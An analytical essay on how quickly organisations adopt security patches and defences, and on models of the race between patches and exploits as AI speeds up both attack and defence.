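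Organisations also tend to discount a threat until they see it. Murphy and Stone cite evidence that companies raise their security spending mostly after an attack, and think many firms have made a fairly reasonable bet that nobody will bother to attack them.

A firm's own history is a poor guide when the odds of an attack change. Suppose each firm has a 1% chance of a serious attack every year. About nine in ten will go a decade without one and may conclude that they spend enough on protection. If AI raises the annual chance to 10%, nine in ten will still get through the following year unharmed, so most will have no reason from their own experience to think the risk has changed.

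Institutions act faster when they can see a threat. The security-ratings company Bitsight (2024) scanned 1.4 million organisations from the outside during 2023. The median time to fix a flaw was 174 days if it was in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws and 621 days if it wasn't. The listed flaws were more severe, which explains some of the difference, but it persisted among flaws rated critical. Among the listed flaws, organisations fixed those that ransomware gangs were known to use about 2.5 times as fast as the rest.

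### Budgets, staff and harmful updates

US federal agencies start planning a budget about 18 months before the year it covers. An agency that discovers a need just after sending in its request may wait nearly two years for the money, unless it can move funds from something else. A company with an annual budget is quicker, but if needs arise at random times, it still waits six months on average for the next round, and then has to invite bids and sign a contract. By then, the best open-weight models may have caught up with the frontier model that prompted the request.

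Money doesn't help much if there aren't enough specialists to hire. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, estimated in 2024 that the world needed 4.8 million more of them. This estimate reflects what employers say they need rather than actual vacancies, so it may be inflated. But Smart Cities Dive reports that an official at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, also blamed a lack of personnel, along with outdated systems, for delays in carrying out security orders. Murphy and Stone add that waiting for an attack before hiring is a worse plan if many firms are attacked at once, because they will all compete for the same few specialists.

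Staff may resist new tools. *Asymmetry by Design* lists distrust of AI systems, difficulty connecting them to old software and employees' attachment to familiar ways of working among the barriers to AI-based defence. It concludes that market incentives alone won't bring adoption in time, even at organisations with strong reasons to want it.

Institutions that delay updates for fear of breaking their systems have a better reason than most late adopters. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows machines a small file meant to help its software recognise a new attack technique. A mismatch between the file and the software crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Some customers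 had chosen to run an older version of the software as a precaution, but that setting did not cover this type of file.

I think the lesson is that CrowdStrike should have sent the file out gradually, not that everyone should wait longer before installing updates.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines it crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed and the rest would have waited an hour or two for a working version. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages. A staged release delays protection by hours, while a monthly patching routine delays it by weeks, but IT managers who had to restart computers after the outage may not make that distinction.

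### What research on adoption can predict

Everett Rogers, the sociologist who did most to popularise the study of how innovations spread, singled out preventive measures as slow to catch on. The adopter spends money or effort now to avoid something that might not have happened anyway, and sees no obvious effect if the measure works.

Rogers is better known for sorting adopters into innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), an early majority (34%), a late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). Rogers got these shares by assuming that adoption times follow a bell curve and cutting it at whole standard deviations from the average, rather than by measuring adoption, so they are the same whether adoption takes a month or a century. The categories are a useful reminder that the last sixth will be very late compared with everyone else, but a planner can't use them to predict how long the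 delay will be.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies arrived faster. The lag ends when a technology reaches a country, not when most people there have it, so it measures something quite different from patch coverage.

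A famous estimate in medicine is that research takes 17 years to reach patients. It comes from Balas and Boren (2000), who added up average delays for separate stages, such as publication and uptake by doctors, using data from different studies. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that researchers had chosen different start and end points, which makes a single average nearly meaningless. Some delay is also desirable, because doctors should wait for promising results to be confirmed.

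These averages are weak evidence of how fast an urgent software patch will spread. A patch costs almost nothing to copy and runs on machines that people already own, while the historical technologies needed factories, wires or years of training. The averages are more relevant to air filters in schools or new controllers in water plants, which somebody has to buy and install. Even there, they describe adoption when nobody was in a particular hurry, so a government that tried could reasonably hope to move faster.

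### Are the slowest organisations hit first?

Murphy and Stone call organisations that lag behind on security "the trailing edge". There are many of them, and they can be large, as Equifax shows. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

In their account, organisations that adopt protection late have survived because skilled attackers were scarce, expensive and afraid of arrest. AI weakens all three constraints. It can carry out much of an attack, coach beginners through the rest, and remove traces of the personal habits that investigators use to identify a culprit. Targets that were not worth a criminal's time become worth attacking. AI also turns published flaws into exploits faster, so by the time a late adopter reaches today's good practice, that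 practice may no longer be enough.

AI may help defenders too. For example, an AI tool that kept an inventory of machines might have found Equifax's forgotten application. But every firm's network is different, so each has to pay for its own installation, and better code review does little for software written long ago. Firms that are slow to adopt defenses benefit most when a supplier does the work for them.

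Some later evidence fits the argument. According to Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, Verizon's 2026 report found that about 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. That made exploited vulnerabilities the most common way in, ahead of stolen credentials, for the first time in the report's 19 years. About half the victims of the PaperCut campaign were schools, and Bitsight had found education heavily exposed and slow to fix flaws. However, PaperCut is popular with schools, so even an attacker who picked its users at random would have hit many schools.

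Bitsight found that organisations with more employees fixed flaws faster. Yet about 85% of those with at least 50,000 employees had a visible flaw from CISA's catalogue during the year, compared with 35% of all organisations. A large network has more places where mistakes can occur. In the 2025 British survey, 74% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 43% of businesses overall, although large firms are probably also better at noticing them.

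The claim that organisations that patch late are hit first is therefore too strong. Attackers who know of a flaw with no patch can break into well-run organisations too, and have good reason to start with valuable ones. Late patchers suffer more afterwards, when the flaw is public and automated attacks target anyone still exposed. Murphy and Stone also predicted a dramatic rise in attacks in the near future, but by October 2026 Rapid7 had not seen one. A fair test would compare break-ins among fast and slow patchers of the same product, but neither the PaperCut figures nor Verizon's allow that comparison.

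### Deadlines that bind

The US government has come closest to an experiment on mandatory patching. In May 2015 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 30 days. Four years later the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, said the average time to patch such a flaw had fallen from 149 days to 20, according to FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*.

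GAO auditors were more reserved, concluding in *Information Technology* (2020) that such directives had often worked but that DHS did not consistently check whether agencies had complied. Agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 detected flaws within 30 days, or 69%, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Finds DHS Directives Effective in Helping Federal Agencies Address Cyber Risks*. An average fix time of 20 days is hard to reconcile with that figure unless most fixes were very quick or the average excludes flaws that were still open. MeriTalk reports that performance against the 30-day target had fallen by more than 20% in the latest year.

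A second directive, in November 2021, created CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws and gave federal agencies a deadline for fixing each one. Its results are more informative because there is a comparison group. CISA reported that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at state and local bodies and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scans but did not have to meet the deadlines. Both groups could see the catalogue, so the difference is an estimate of how much the obligation added, but a rough one because the groups differ in money, staff and starting point.

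In Bitsight's independent scans, federal agencies met one-week deadlines for critical flaws 54% of the time, compared with 34% for other organisations. The order clearly helped, but agencies still missed nearly half of these deadlines.

CISA's 2021 directive made federal agencies report their progress on patching but did not penalise those that were late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Being checked may have been enough to get many of them to patch. Before WannaCry, by contrast, NHS Digital could neither order hospitals to patch nor check whether they had.

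CISA (2026) replaced these rules in June with a directive that cites AI's potential to shorten the time before attacks. Agencies must now fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. CISA found that only 1% of agencies' flaws needed such speed and that more than 60% could wait for the next regular upgrade, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Letting most fixes wait makes the three-day deadline more realistic for agencies that have lost staff. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timetable, so there are no results yet. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory for its suppliers by the same date.

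The PHP flaws show a limit of any such deadline, because attackers had begun trying to exploit them before a fix existed. According to Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, CISA added the flaws to its catalogue on the evening of Monday 26 October and told agencies to patch by Thursday. That deadline fell eight days after the fix came out.

### Suppliers and defaults

Rules for suppliers can help customers who would never act on their own. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that learn of attacks on a flaw in their product to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. From December 2027, manufacturers must also provide security updates for as long as they expect the product to be in use, normally at least five years, and switch on automatic security updates where appropriate. The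 reporting duty is less than three months old, too recent to show an effect. The automatic-update rule makes allowances for industrial equipment, where a badly timed update could stop production, so it will do least for some of the systems that are slowest to be updated.

A supplier can also change a default without waiting for a law. In 2018 a Google engineer said fewer than one in ten active accounts used two-step verification, about seven years after the company introduced it. In 2021 Google began switching it on automatically. It had enrolled more than 150 million people by early 2022, and it reported that break-ins to their accounts had fallen by half. Google started with people who already had a backup way to log in, which made them easy to enroll, but most of them had not turned on two-step verification themselves despite seven years of encouragement.

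Default protections can take effect within hours when the supplier controls the system. The journalist Brian Krebs (2026) reports in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that Cloudflare deployed firewall rules against the PHP flaws at 3:02 UTC on 21 October, about 11 hours before PHP's developers released their fix. The owners of the websites behind that firewall did not need to do anything. CrowdStrike's bad file reached millions of machines through the same kind of central control, which is why staged releases matter more as suppliers take over the work of protecting systems.

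### Liability and insurance

The best evidence that liability speeds up adoption comes from payment cards. Visa announced in 2011 that, from October 2015, American shops without chip-card terminals would generally bear the cost of counterfeit fraud that a chip would have prevented. Visa counted 392,000 US locations accepting chip cards in September 2015 and 3.1 million at the end of 2018. Counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded fell by 76%, though some criminals moved to online fraud. After four years' notice and three years of liability, about a third of storefronts still had not switched.

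Blame for a hack is much harder to assign. Murphy and Stone want people to be able to sue a company that loses their data after failing to meet a minimum legal standard. They concede that this would mostly influence large firms, since small ones may not know about the risk. For small firms, they propose subsidised security audits.

Insurers can set conditions without a new law. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many began to require multi-factor authentication before they would offer cover. *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers may adopt the three-day federal patching deadline as a benchmark, although it doesn't bind them. The British government says that organisations with its Cyber Essentials certificate, which requires them to install important updates within 14 days, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations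 are more likely to seek a certificate, so certification probably explains only part of the difference.

### Emergencies, and acting before one

COVID-19 vaccination shows how fast adoption can be when a government pays for nearly everything. The US programme Operation Warp Speed funded large-scale production while trials were still running, and accepted that it might have to throw the doses away. Britain gave its first dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020. Half of adults had received a first dose 102 days later, and about 88% had after 223 days. Getting from half to 88% took longer than reaching half, although it covered fewer people, partly because supplies were limited and second doses had to be given, and partly because the remaining people were harder to reach or persuade.

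The pandemic had already killed well over a million people when that campaign began. Most of the other measures here also followed serious damage.

| Measure | Date | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall on by default in Windows XP | August 2004 | The Blaster worm, a year earlier |
| US chip-card liability | Announced in 2011 | Years of ordinary card fraud, but no single disaster |
| 30-day federal patching deadline | May 2015 | Officials had discovered a huge theft of federal personnel records in April |
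| Google's automatic two-step verification | 2021 | Routine account theft, but no single disaster |
| CISA's catalogue and deadlines | November 2021 | The SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Proposed in 2022 | WannaCry and later attacks through suppliers |
| Three-day federal deadline | June 2026 | Rapid progress in AI hacking, but no AI-driven disaster on the scale of WannaCry |

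Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, almost two years before Blaster, but Microsoft left it switched off. Visa and Google acted without a catastrophe to prompt them because losses were already occurring every day, and because each could change the terms for millions of others without persuading them individually.

The clearest case of a whole society acting in advance is the year 2000 problem, when programs that stored years as two digits were due to fail at the turn of the century. US federal agencies reported that about a fifth of their most important systems were ready in mid-1997 and nearly all of them by the end of 1999. Everyone knew the date and nobody could postpone it. Defenders preparing for AI-driven attacks have only an estimate of the date, based on how long open-weight models have taken to catch up. A manager who wants to delay the work until the next budget can always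 argue that the estimate is wrong.

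## A model of one race between a patch and an exploit

Defenders could still be late even if they knew exactly when attackers would get a new capability. How late depends on a few speeds, and a model with three numbers can show which speed matters most.

### The simplest version

A capability appears in a frontier model on day 0 and reaches attackers after L days. The defence is ready after r days, and from then on the share of systems without it halves every h days. If the defence is ready before the attackers arrive, the unprotected share on the day they arrive is

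u = 2^(−(L − r)/h).

If the defence is not ready by then, nobody is protected and u is 100%.

If L is 180 days, roughly the measured lag in hacking, and r is 60 days, 120 days are left for installation. If h is 100 days, the unprotected share halves 1.2 times in that period, and 44% of systems are still exposed when attackers arrive. If h is 30 days, it halves four times, and 6% are exposed. The difference in total time exposed keeps growing after that, because installation continues at the same rate in each case. Averaged over all systems, including those already patched, the further exposure is u × h / ln 2 days per system, which is 63 days when h is 100 and less than three when h is 30.

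In this model, finishing the defence a day sooner reduces exposure exactly as much as delaying attackers by a day. With h at 100 days, gaining 30 days either way lowers the exposed share from 44% to 35%. Installing twice as fast instead lowers it to 19%. But if the defence is ready only on day 170, faster installation hardly helps, since 79% of systems are exposed even with h at 30 days. Speeding up installation is therefore the priority for most software patches, while for a vaccine that doesn't exist yet it may be better to reduce r.

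The formula assumes that everybody adopts eventually. If a share s never does, the unprotected share becomes

u = s + (1 − s) × 2^(−(L − r)/h).

Suppose s is 9%, the share of cases that Qualys found still open a year after CISA had listed the flaw. With h at 30 days, 15% of systems are exposed on day 180 instead of 6%. Cutting h to 15 days lowers that 15% only to just over 9%, whereas without the never-patched systems it would lower the 6% to 0.4%. Once the unprotected share of the other 91% has halved a little more than three times, which takes about 100 days at h = 30, most of the systems still exposed will never be patched. Faster patching doesn't protect these systems, so their owners have to replace them, disconnect them or put a firewall in front of them.

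### How much protection is enough

Whether 6% is a good result depends on the kind of harm. If criminals steal from each unprotected site separately, the damage is roughly proportional to the unprotected share, so cutting that share from 44% to 6% prevents most of the damage.

Some harms need only one breach. An attacker who wants to poison a widely used software update, or to buy dangerous DNA, needs only one careless supplier. If a share u of n independent sites is unprotected, the chance that at least one is open is

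1 − (1 − u)^n.

If 1% of sites are unprotected, the chance that at least one of 500 is unprotected is 99%. Getting that chance below 10% would mean cutting the unprotected share to about 0.02%. Starting from 100%, that takes just over 12 halvings, or about a year at h = 30 days, and it is impossible if even a small group never adopts. Even very urgent patching rarely gets that far. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that became public in 2014, was among the most publicised ever. Almost two months later, 3% of the secure websites among the million most popular were still vulnerable, according to a study cited in *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

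The 99% figure depends on the sites being independent. If one supplier updates all 500 at once and has a 1% chance of being late, the chance that at least one site is open is only 1%, but if one is open, all 500 are. Attackers also have to find an open site before they can breach it, which is easy on the public internet and much harder inside a disconnected plant.

Harms that spread can be stopped with less coverage. If each infected person or machine would infect R others with no protection in place, it infects about u × R others when a share u of the population is unprotected. The outbreak shrinks if that number is below one, so coverage has to exceed 1 − 1/R. With R at 2, covering just over half the population is enough, and even the slow installers in the example would reach that level.

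| Harm | 44% unprotected (h = 100) | 6% unprotected (h = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thefts from 500 sites | 218 sites open | 31 sites open |
| One breach among 500 sites is enough | An open site is practically certain | An open site is practically certain |
| Spread with R = 2 | 0.9 new cases per case, so it dies out | 0.1, so it dies out |
| Spread with R = 5 | 2.2 new cases per case, so it grows | 0.3, so it dies out |

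This is less reassuring for computer worms than for diseases. A worm that scans the internet might reach 100 other vulnerable machines before anyone cleans up the first, which would put the threshold at 99%. The calculation also assumes that the defence works perfectly and that contacts are random. If a vaccine prevents 60% of infections and R is 3, vaccinating everybody would not stop the spread. A worm can also spread among unprotected hospitals that share a network, even when the country as a whole is above the threshold.

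### Lohn and Jackson's model

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the shorter race over a single flaw, replacing the three fixed numbers with curves fitted to data. It measures time from when the flaw becomes public.

The first curve describes how long developers take to write a patch. In the data Lohn and Jackson used, 78% of flaws already had a patch when they became public. For the other 22%, the share with a patch after t days follows a Weibull curve, a standard formula for waiting times:

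W(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57).

Because the exponent, 0.57, is below one, the longer a flaw goes unpatched, the less likely it is to get a patch on any given day. By this formula, half of these flaws have a patch after about 10 days, but the average wait is 29 days because a few wait for months.

Installation follows an exponential curve:

D(t) = 1 − e^(−t/144).

The time constant of 144 days means that half of the machines install the patch within 100 days of its release. Nobody can install a patch before it exists, so the total delay is the sum of the two waits. To find the share of machines patched by day t, we take each possible installation time τ, multiply its probability by the chance that the patch was ready τ days before t, and add up the results:

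P(t) = ∫₀ᵗ W(t − τ) × (1/144) e^(−τ/144) dτ.

Mathematicians call this a convolution. The paper prints it incorrectly, with the cumulative curve D(τ) where the density (1/144)e^(−τ/144) belongs. The printed version implies that more than 500% of machines are patched by day 55. The error seems to be only a misprint, because the corrected formula reproduces the paper's results.

The third curve gives the share of flaws that have an exploit after t days:

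X(t) = 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t).

This formula multiplies a power law, which keeps growing, by an exponential that eventually limits its growth. Lohn and Jackson fitted it to ExploitDB, a public collection of exploits, and found that a private exploit developer's records had a similar shape. About half of the flaws have an exploit after 50 days, and the share levels off near 80%. The formula begins to fall after day 442, which a running total cannot do, so it is usable only for about the first year.

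The exploitable share is the share of machines without the patch multiplied by the share of flaws with an exploit:

(1 − P(t)) × X(t).

The exploitable share peaks at 41% on day 55, when 78% of machines are unpatched and 52% of flaws have an exploit. It is lower before then because fewer flaws have an exploit, and lower afterwards because fewer machines are unpatched. After a year, 79% of flaws have an exploit but only 11% of machines are unpatched, so the exploitable share is 8.5%. These figures are averages over many flaws. For a single flaw on day 55, about 78% of machines are exploitable if an exploit exists, and none are if it doesn't.

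### Speeding up one stage at a time

The model is mainly useful for showing what happens when technology speeds up one part of the race. The figures in this table come from rerunning the model with the published parameters.

| Change | Peak exploitable share | Share on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% on day 55 | 37% |
| Patches written instantly | 36% on day 45 | 31% |
| Installation five times as fast | 28% on day 18 | 10% |
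| Exploits written instantly | 100% on day 0 | 60% |
| Exploits and patches written instantly | 100% on day 0 | 50% |
| Exploits written instantly, installation five times as fast | 100% on day 0 | 15% |

If AI could write both exploits and patches instantly, defenders would be worse off on day 100 than they were in 2022. On average, it takes 29 days for a patch to be written and another 144 days for someone to install it on a given machine, so instant patches would shorten the total delay by only a sixth. Instant exploits, however, would eliminate the period before an exploit exists, when slow installation does no harm.

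Across all flaws, instant patch writing helps even less, because most flaws already have a patch on the day they become public. Claude can still help an overworked maintainer by drafting a fix, but in this model that would protect the public much less than getting existing fixes installed.

Lohn and Jackson's policy brief of the same title contains a second slip. It says that installing patches five times as fast would reduce the number of exposed computers on day 100 "by 400 percent", but a number of computers can't fall by more than 100%. The phrase would normally mean that the old figure was five times the new one. With the published parameters, the exposed share falls from 37% to just under 10%, so the old figure is closer to four times the new one.

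This also affects the brief's claim that instant patch writing would reduce day-100 exposure "twenty times less" than faster installation. Measured in the same way, faster installation cuts exposure by about 74% and instant patch writing by 17%, a ratio of a little over four. The brief's advice to prioritise installation still holds after this correction.

### Which inputs are out of date

The patch-writing curve comes from a 2017 study, but it still fits recent data well. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) examined 937 records of flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed. It found a median window of 9 days and a mean of 34, close to the curve's 10 and 29. The records cover attacked flaws rather than all flaws without a patch, so the match may be partly luck.

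The installation curve was probably too slow even in 2022. Lohn and Jackson took from Nappa's 2015 study that, for half of all vulnerabilities, the patch reaches half of the affected machines within about 100 days. The study's median time to reach half of the machines was actually 45 days, which would make the time constant 65 days instead of 144. The exploitable share would then peak at 34% after about a month and fall to 22% by day 100.

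Newer data suggest that a single time constant is the wrong description. For known exploited flaws, Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* adds to the figure of 35% still open after 28 days, with 68.1% open after a week, 20.6% after 91 days, 13.4% after 182 days and 9.0% after 364 days. The halving time of the open share rose from 22 days between days 7 and 28 to 82 days between days 28 and 91, and to 317 days in the second half of the year.

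For the first month, the Qualys data resemble the fivefold speed-up that Lohn and Jackson imagined, which would leave 38% open on day 28. But by day 91, that speed-up would leave only 4% open, about a fifth of the share Qualys found. After a year, Qualys found 9.0% still open, slightly more than the 8.0% given by the original 144-day curve.

We would expect this slowdown from a mixture of fast and slow machines, because the fast ones are patched first and the slow ones remain. Qualys reports median fix times consistently under 14 days for desktops and similar devices, compared with 125 days for a flaw in the WebLogic application server and 232 days for one in Cisco's IOS XE network software. If the exposed share of each group halved once every median fix time, 0.3% of the desktops and 70% of the Cisco equipment would still be exposed after the 120 days in the simple example, so an average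 over both groups would be a poor guide to either.

The exploit curve is harder to update. It starts at zero on day 0, but many attacks now begin before disclosure, which is why Mandiant's average time-to-exploit is negative. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker whose median for 2025 is zero, although the tracker rounds same-day cases to zero and has changed its sources over time.

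VulnCheck's data suggest that the 2022 curve is out of date mainly at its beginning. Among flaws with first evidence of exploitation in early 2026, that evidence appeared by the day of publication for 23%, within a month for 39% and within a year for 70%. The 2022 curve gives 0%, 44% and 79%. The comparison is loose because VulnCheck counts attacks and the curve counts exploits, which usually exist somewhat before the attacks.

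Instant exploit writing was a thought experiment in 2022, but AI agents can now do part of it. Wijayadi and colleagues gave agents the old and patched versions of 100 programs as compiled files, without source code or a description of the flaw. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6, triggered the flaw in 88% of cases and produced a working exploit in 20%. Kimi K3 triggered the flaw in 64% of cases but produced no working exploits.

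On 20 of the programs, having the patched version raised Codex's success rate from 10% to 25%. This supports the idea that patches help attackers, but the difference is only three programs. With standard protections switched on, Codex succeeded on two of the 20 programs it had exploited before. Defenders should therefore not assume that every patch will lead to an exploit the same day, although stronger models than GPT-5.6 are already available.

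### Rerunning it with newer data

We can't yet draw a reliable exploit curve for 2026, but we can bound the answer. The table combines Qualys's patching data with two extreme cases, one where attackers write exploits at the 2022 pace and one where they have an exploit on day 0. In both cases, we assume that patches are also ready on day 0.

| Day | Original 2022 model | New patching data, 2022 exploit curve | New patching data, instant exploits |
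|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26% | 18% | 68% |
| 28 | 38% | 15% | 35% |
| 91 | 39% | 12% | 21% |
| 182 | 26% | 10% | 13% |
| 364 | 9% | 7% | 9% |

Attackers' speed matters much more in the first week than after six months, when it makes very little difference. If a fifth of flaws had an exploit on day 0 and the rest followed the old curve, the exploitable share would be 28% on day 7 and 19% on day 28. A fifth seems a more realistic guess for ordinary flaws than either extreme, since it is close to both VulnCheck's 23% and the best agent's 20%.

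Attackers were already using these flaws when Qualys started timing, so the instant-exploit column applies and the other column gives only a lower bound. The data also cover flaws that organisations had been told to treat as urgent, so they don't show that patching in general is this much faster than the 2022 model assumed.

The share of machines left unpatched can also be the wrong measure. If one unpatched machine is enough to let an attacker into a company, Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws matters more than the 9% of cases still open after a year. If each of 100 machines has an independent 9% chance of being unpatched, at least one almost certainly is.

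### What the model leaves out

Most flaws never get an exploit. A study cited in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities (about 4%). If the exploit curve levelled off at 4% instead of 80%, the 41% peak would shrink to about 2%. The model applies to flaws that somebody considers worth exploiting, and it would greatly exaggerate the danger from a randomly chosen flaw.

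In the same study, half of the exploits appeared within two days but the mean time was 91 days, so a defender who planned around the mean would usually be far too late.

The model also leaves out attacks before disclosure. Attackers were using Follina, a flaw in a Windows support tool that could be triggered with a Word document, 30 days before it became public. Qualys multiplied the number of vulnerable machines by the days each stayed open, which gave about 33,000 machine-days for an average affected organisation with 400 such machines. Around 36% of that came before disclosure, so patching every machine on the day of disclosure would not have prevented it. Another 19% came in the next 23 days, while the organisation was fixing roughly the first half of its machines, and 44% came afterwards.

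Defenders can shorten that earlier period only by finding flaws before attackers do. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms that had no access to Mythos Preview. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, mostly because a smaller share of flaws were already under attack when they became public.

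This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer. The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited could therefore have fallen mostly because more flaws were disclosed. Mosk also found that the firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but notes that this doesn't show when customers installed the fixes.

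The formula multiplies two averages, which assumes that patching and exploit writing are independent. But news of an attack makes some organisations patch faster, which lowers exposure, and attackers may prefer flaws in equipment they know is slow to update, which raises it. It is unclear which effect is larger. The model also considers only whether an exploit exists and ignores how many attackers have it, although one spy group with a secret exploit is a different threat from thousands of criminals with a public one. A study cited in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* found that attacks on a flaw could increase up to 100,000-fold after its disclosure.

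Finally, the model follows one flaw at a time and assumes that patching speed doesn't depend on how many other flaws are waiting to be patched. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) lists some features a fuller model needs, including limited staff, testing and release schedules, links between systems, and attackers who adapt to defenders. Its simulation uses invented data, so it can't supply realistic values for these features. But limited capacity clearly matters, since the backlog in the Qualys records grew in 2025 although organisations were not working more slowly. Modelling limited capacity requires a queue of flaws, as in the work of Cosandal and colleagues, rather than a single race.

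## Models in which AI speeds up both attack and defence

Lohn and Jackson model what happens when technology speeds up one stage of a race over a single flaw, but both attackers and defenders can use AI. If AI doubled the speed of every step, each race would take half as long and the same side would still win. In practice, AI speeds up some steps much more than others, and models of this contest differ mainly in which steps AI speeds up.

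### When both sides search harder

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how an attacker's prospects change as investments "scale", meaning that both sides invest more while the ratio between their investments stays the same. Investment can be money, soldiers or the ability to find software flaws, so an AI tool that lets each side find twice as many flaws counts as doubling both investments.

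Defence has been compared to building a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half of the border, so a defender who finishes the wall becomes much more than twice as safe as one who builds half of it.

In their model of software, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. Any flaw that the defender finds is useless to the attacker, who is left with, on average,

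A × (1 − D/N).

If the attacker and defender each find 10 flaws out of 100, they will rarely find the same ones, and the attacker keeps nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker keeps 25. If each finds 90, the attacker again keeps nine, and if both find all 100, the attacker keeps none. Equal growth in the number of flaws found therefore helps the attacker until each side is finding half of them, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

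They expect the pattern wherever a defender can eventually cover every point of attack and covering a point makes it safe. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss. If 4% of missiles get through, four hit in an attack of 100 and 40 hit in an attack of 1,000, even if the defender also fires ten times as many interceptors.

Software patching may be closer to missile defence than the model implies, because finding a flaw doesn't fix it. If defenders find flaws but fix only a share f of them before the attacker can use them, the attacker keeps A × (1 − f × D/N) flaws.

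| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Attacker keeps, if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

In this model, the phase that favours defenders never arrives unless they fix more than half of the vulnerabilities they find. Of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported to open-source projects, 12% had been patched, though this may understate how many will be fixed because many of the reports were recent. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed the vulnerabilities it found in Firefox within one release. Better AI could therefore already be making a browser safer while making a volunteer-run project easier to attack.

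Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that attackers and defenders might find more of the same flaws with automated tools than with human experts, which would favour the defender. Greater overlap seems likely if both sides run similar models on the same code, but it protects users only if the defender also fixes the flaws.

The model also leaves out change over time. Each side makes its whole investment at once, and no new flaws are added. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that allowing several rounds would not change the basic pattern, but had not explored this in depth. They think defence would clearly have the advantage in the long run if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

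### A surge of discoveries, then a floor

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* replaces the fixed stock of flaws with one that new code keeps adding to, and limits defenders' capacity for repairs. Under these assumptions, the initial effect of faster discovery differs from its later effect.

Suppose a large program contains 1,000 hidden flaws. Each year its developers add 100 and researchers find a tenth of the hidden ones, so the total stays at 1,000. AI then makes discovery ten times as fast. Researchers at first find flaws at a rate of 1,000 a year, but the total shrinks. After a few years they are back to finding about 100 a year, because they can't keep finding flaws faster than developers add them. The program then has about 100 hidden flaws instead of 1,000.

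Getting there can take a long time. If the developers can fix 150 flaws a year, which was plenty before, the backlog of known flaws peaks at about 700 after three years and takes 18 years to clear. If they can fix 300 a year, it peaks at about 400 and clears in four and a half years. Doubling the capacity has such a large effect because it quadruples the number of repairs left for the backlog after dealing with new flaws, from 50 a year to 200.

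If AI-written code introduces more flaws, the long-run level of unfixed flaws rises too. A team that can fix 150 flaws a year will never catch up if developers, or their AI models, start adding 200 a year.

The paper's simulation of an invented network, with discovery eight times as fast, supports spending on repairs. Doubling repair capacity lowered the risk score to 0.66, while weakening the connections between machines by 60% left it at 0.83. However, the abstract says that separating machines can work better than faster repair.

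### Attackers who multiply while a flaw waits

A backlog of unrepaired flaws is more dangerous if many attackers target them. Cosandal and colleagues' model, a "queue of branching processes", combines a repair queue with a growing population of attackers.

Flaws appear in software at random, and each one stays hidden from defenders until one of them finds it. It then joins a queue, and defenders patch flaws in the order they found them. Meanwhile, attackers find the flaw independently. Each active attacker also draws in others, as might happen when criminals share an exploit. An attacker exploits the flaw once and then leaves. Risk in the model is the average number of exploits per flaw before the patch is ready.

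The number of attackers exploiting an open flaw grows exponentially if existing attackers attract newcomers faster than attackers leave. Whether defenders can contain this growth depends on how quickly they find flaws and how much spare patching capacity they have. If a team can patch ten flaws a week and receives eight, each flaw takes half a week on average to be patched, including time spent waiting in the queue. If the team receives nine, the average doubles to a week.

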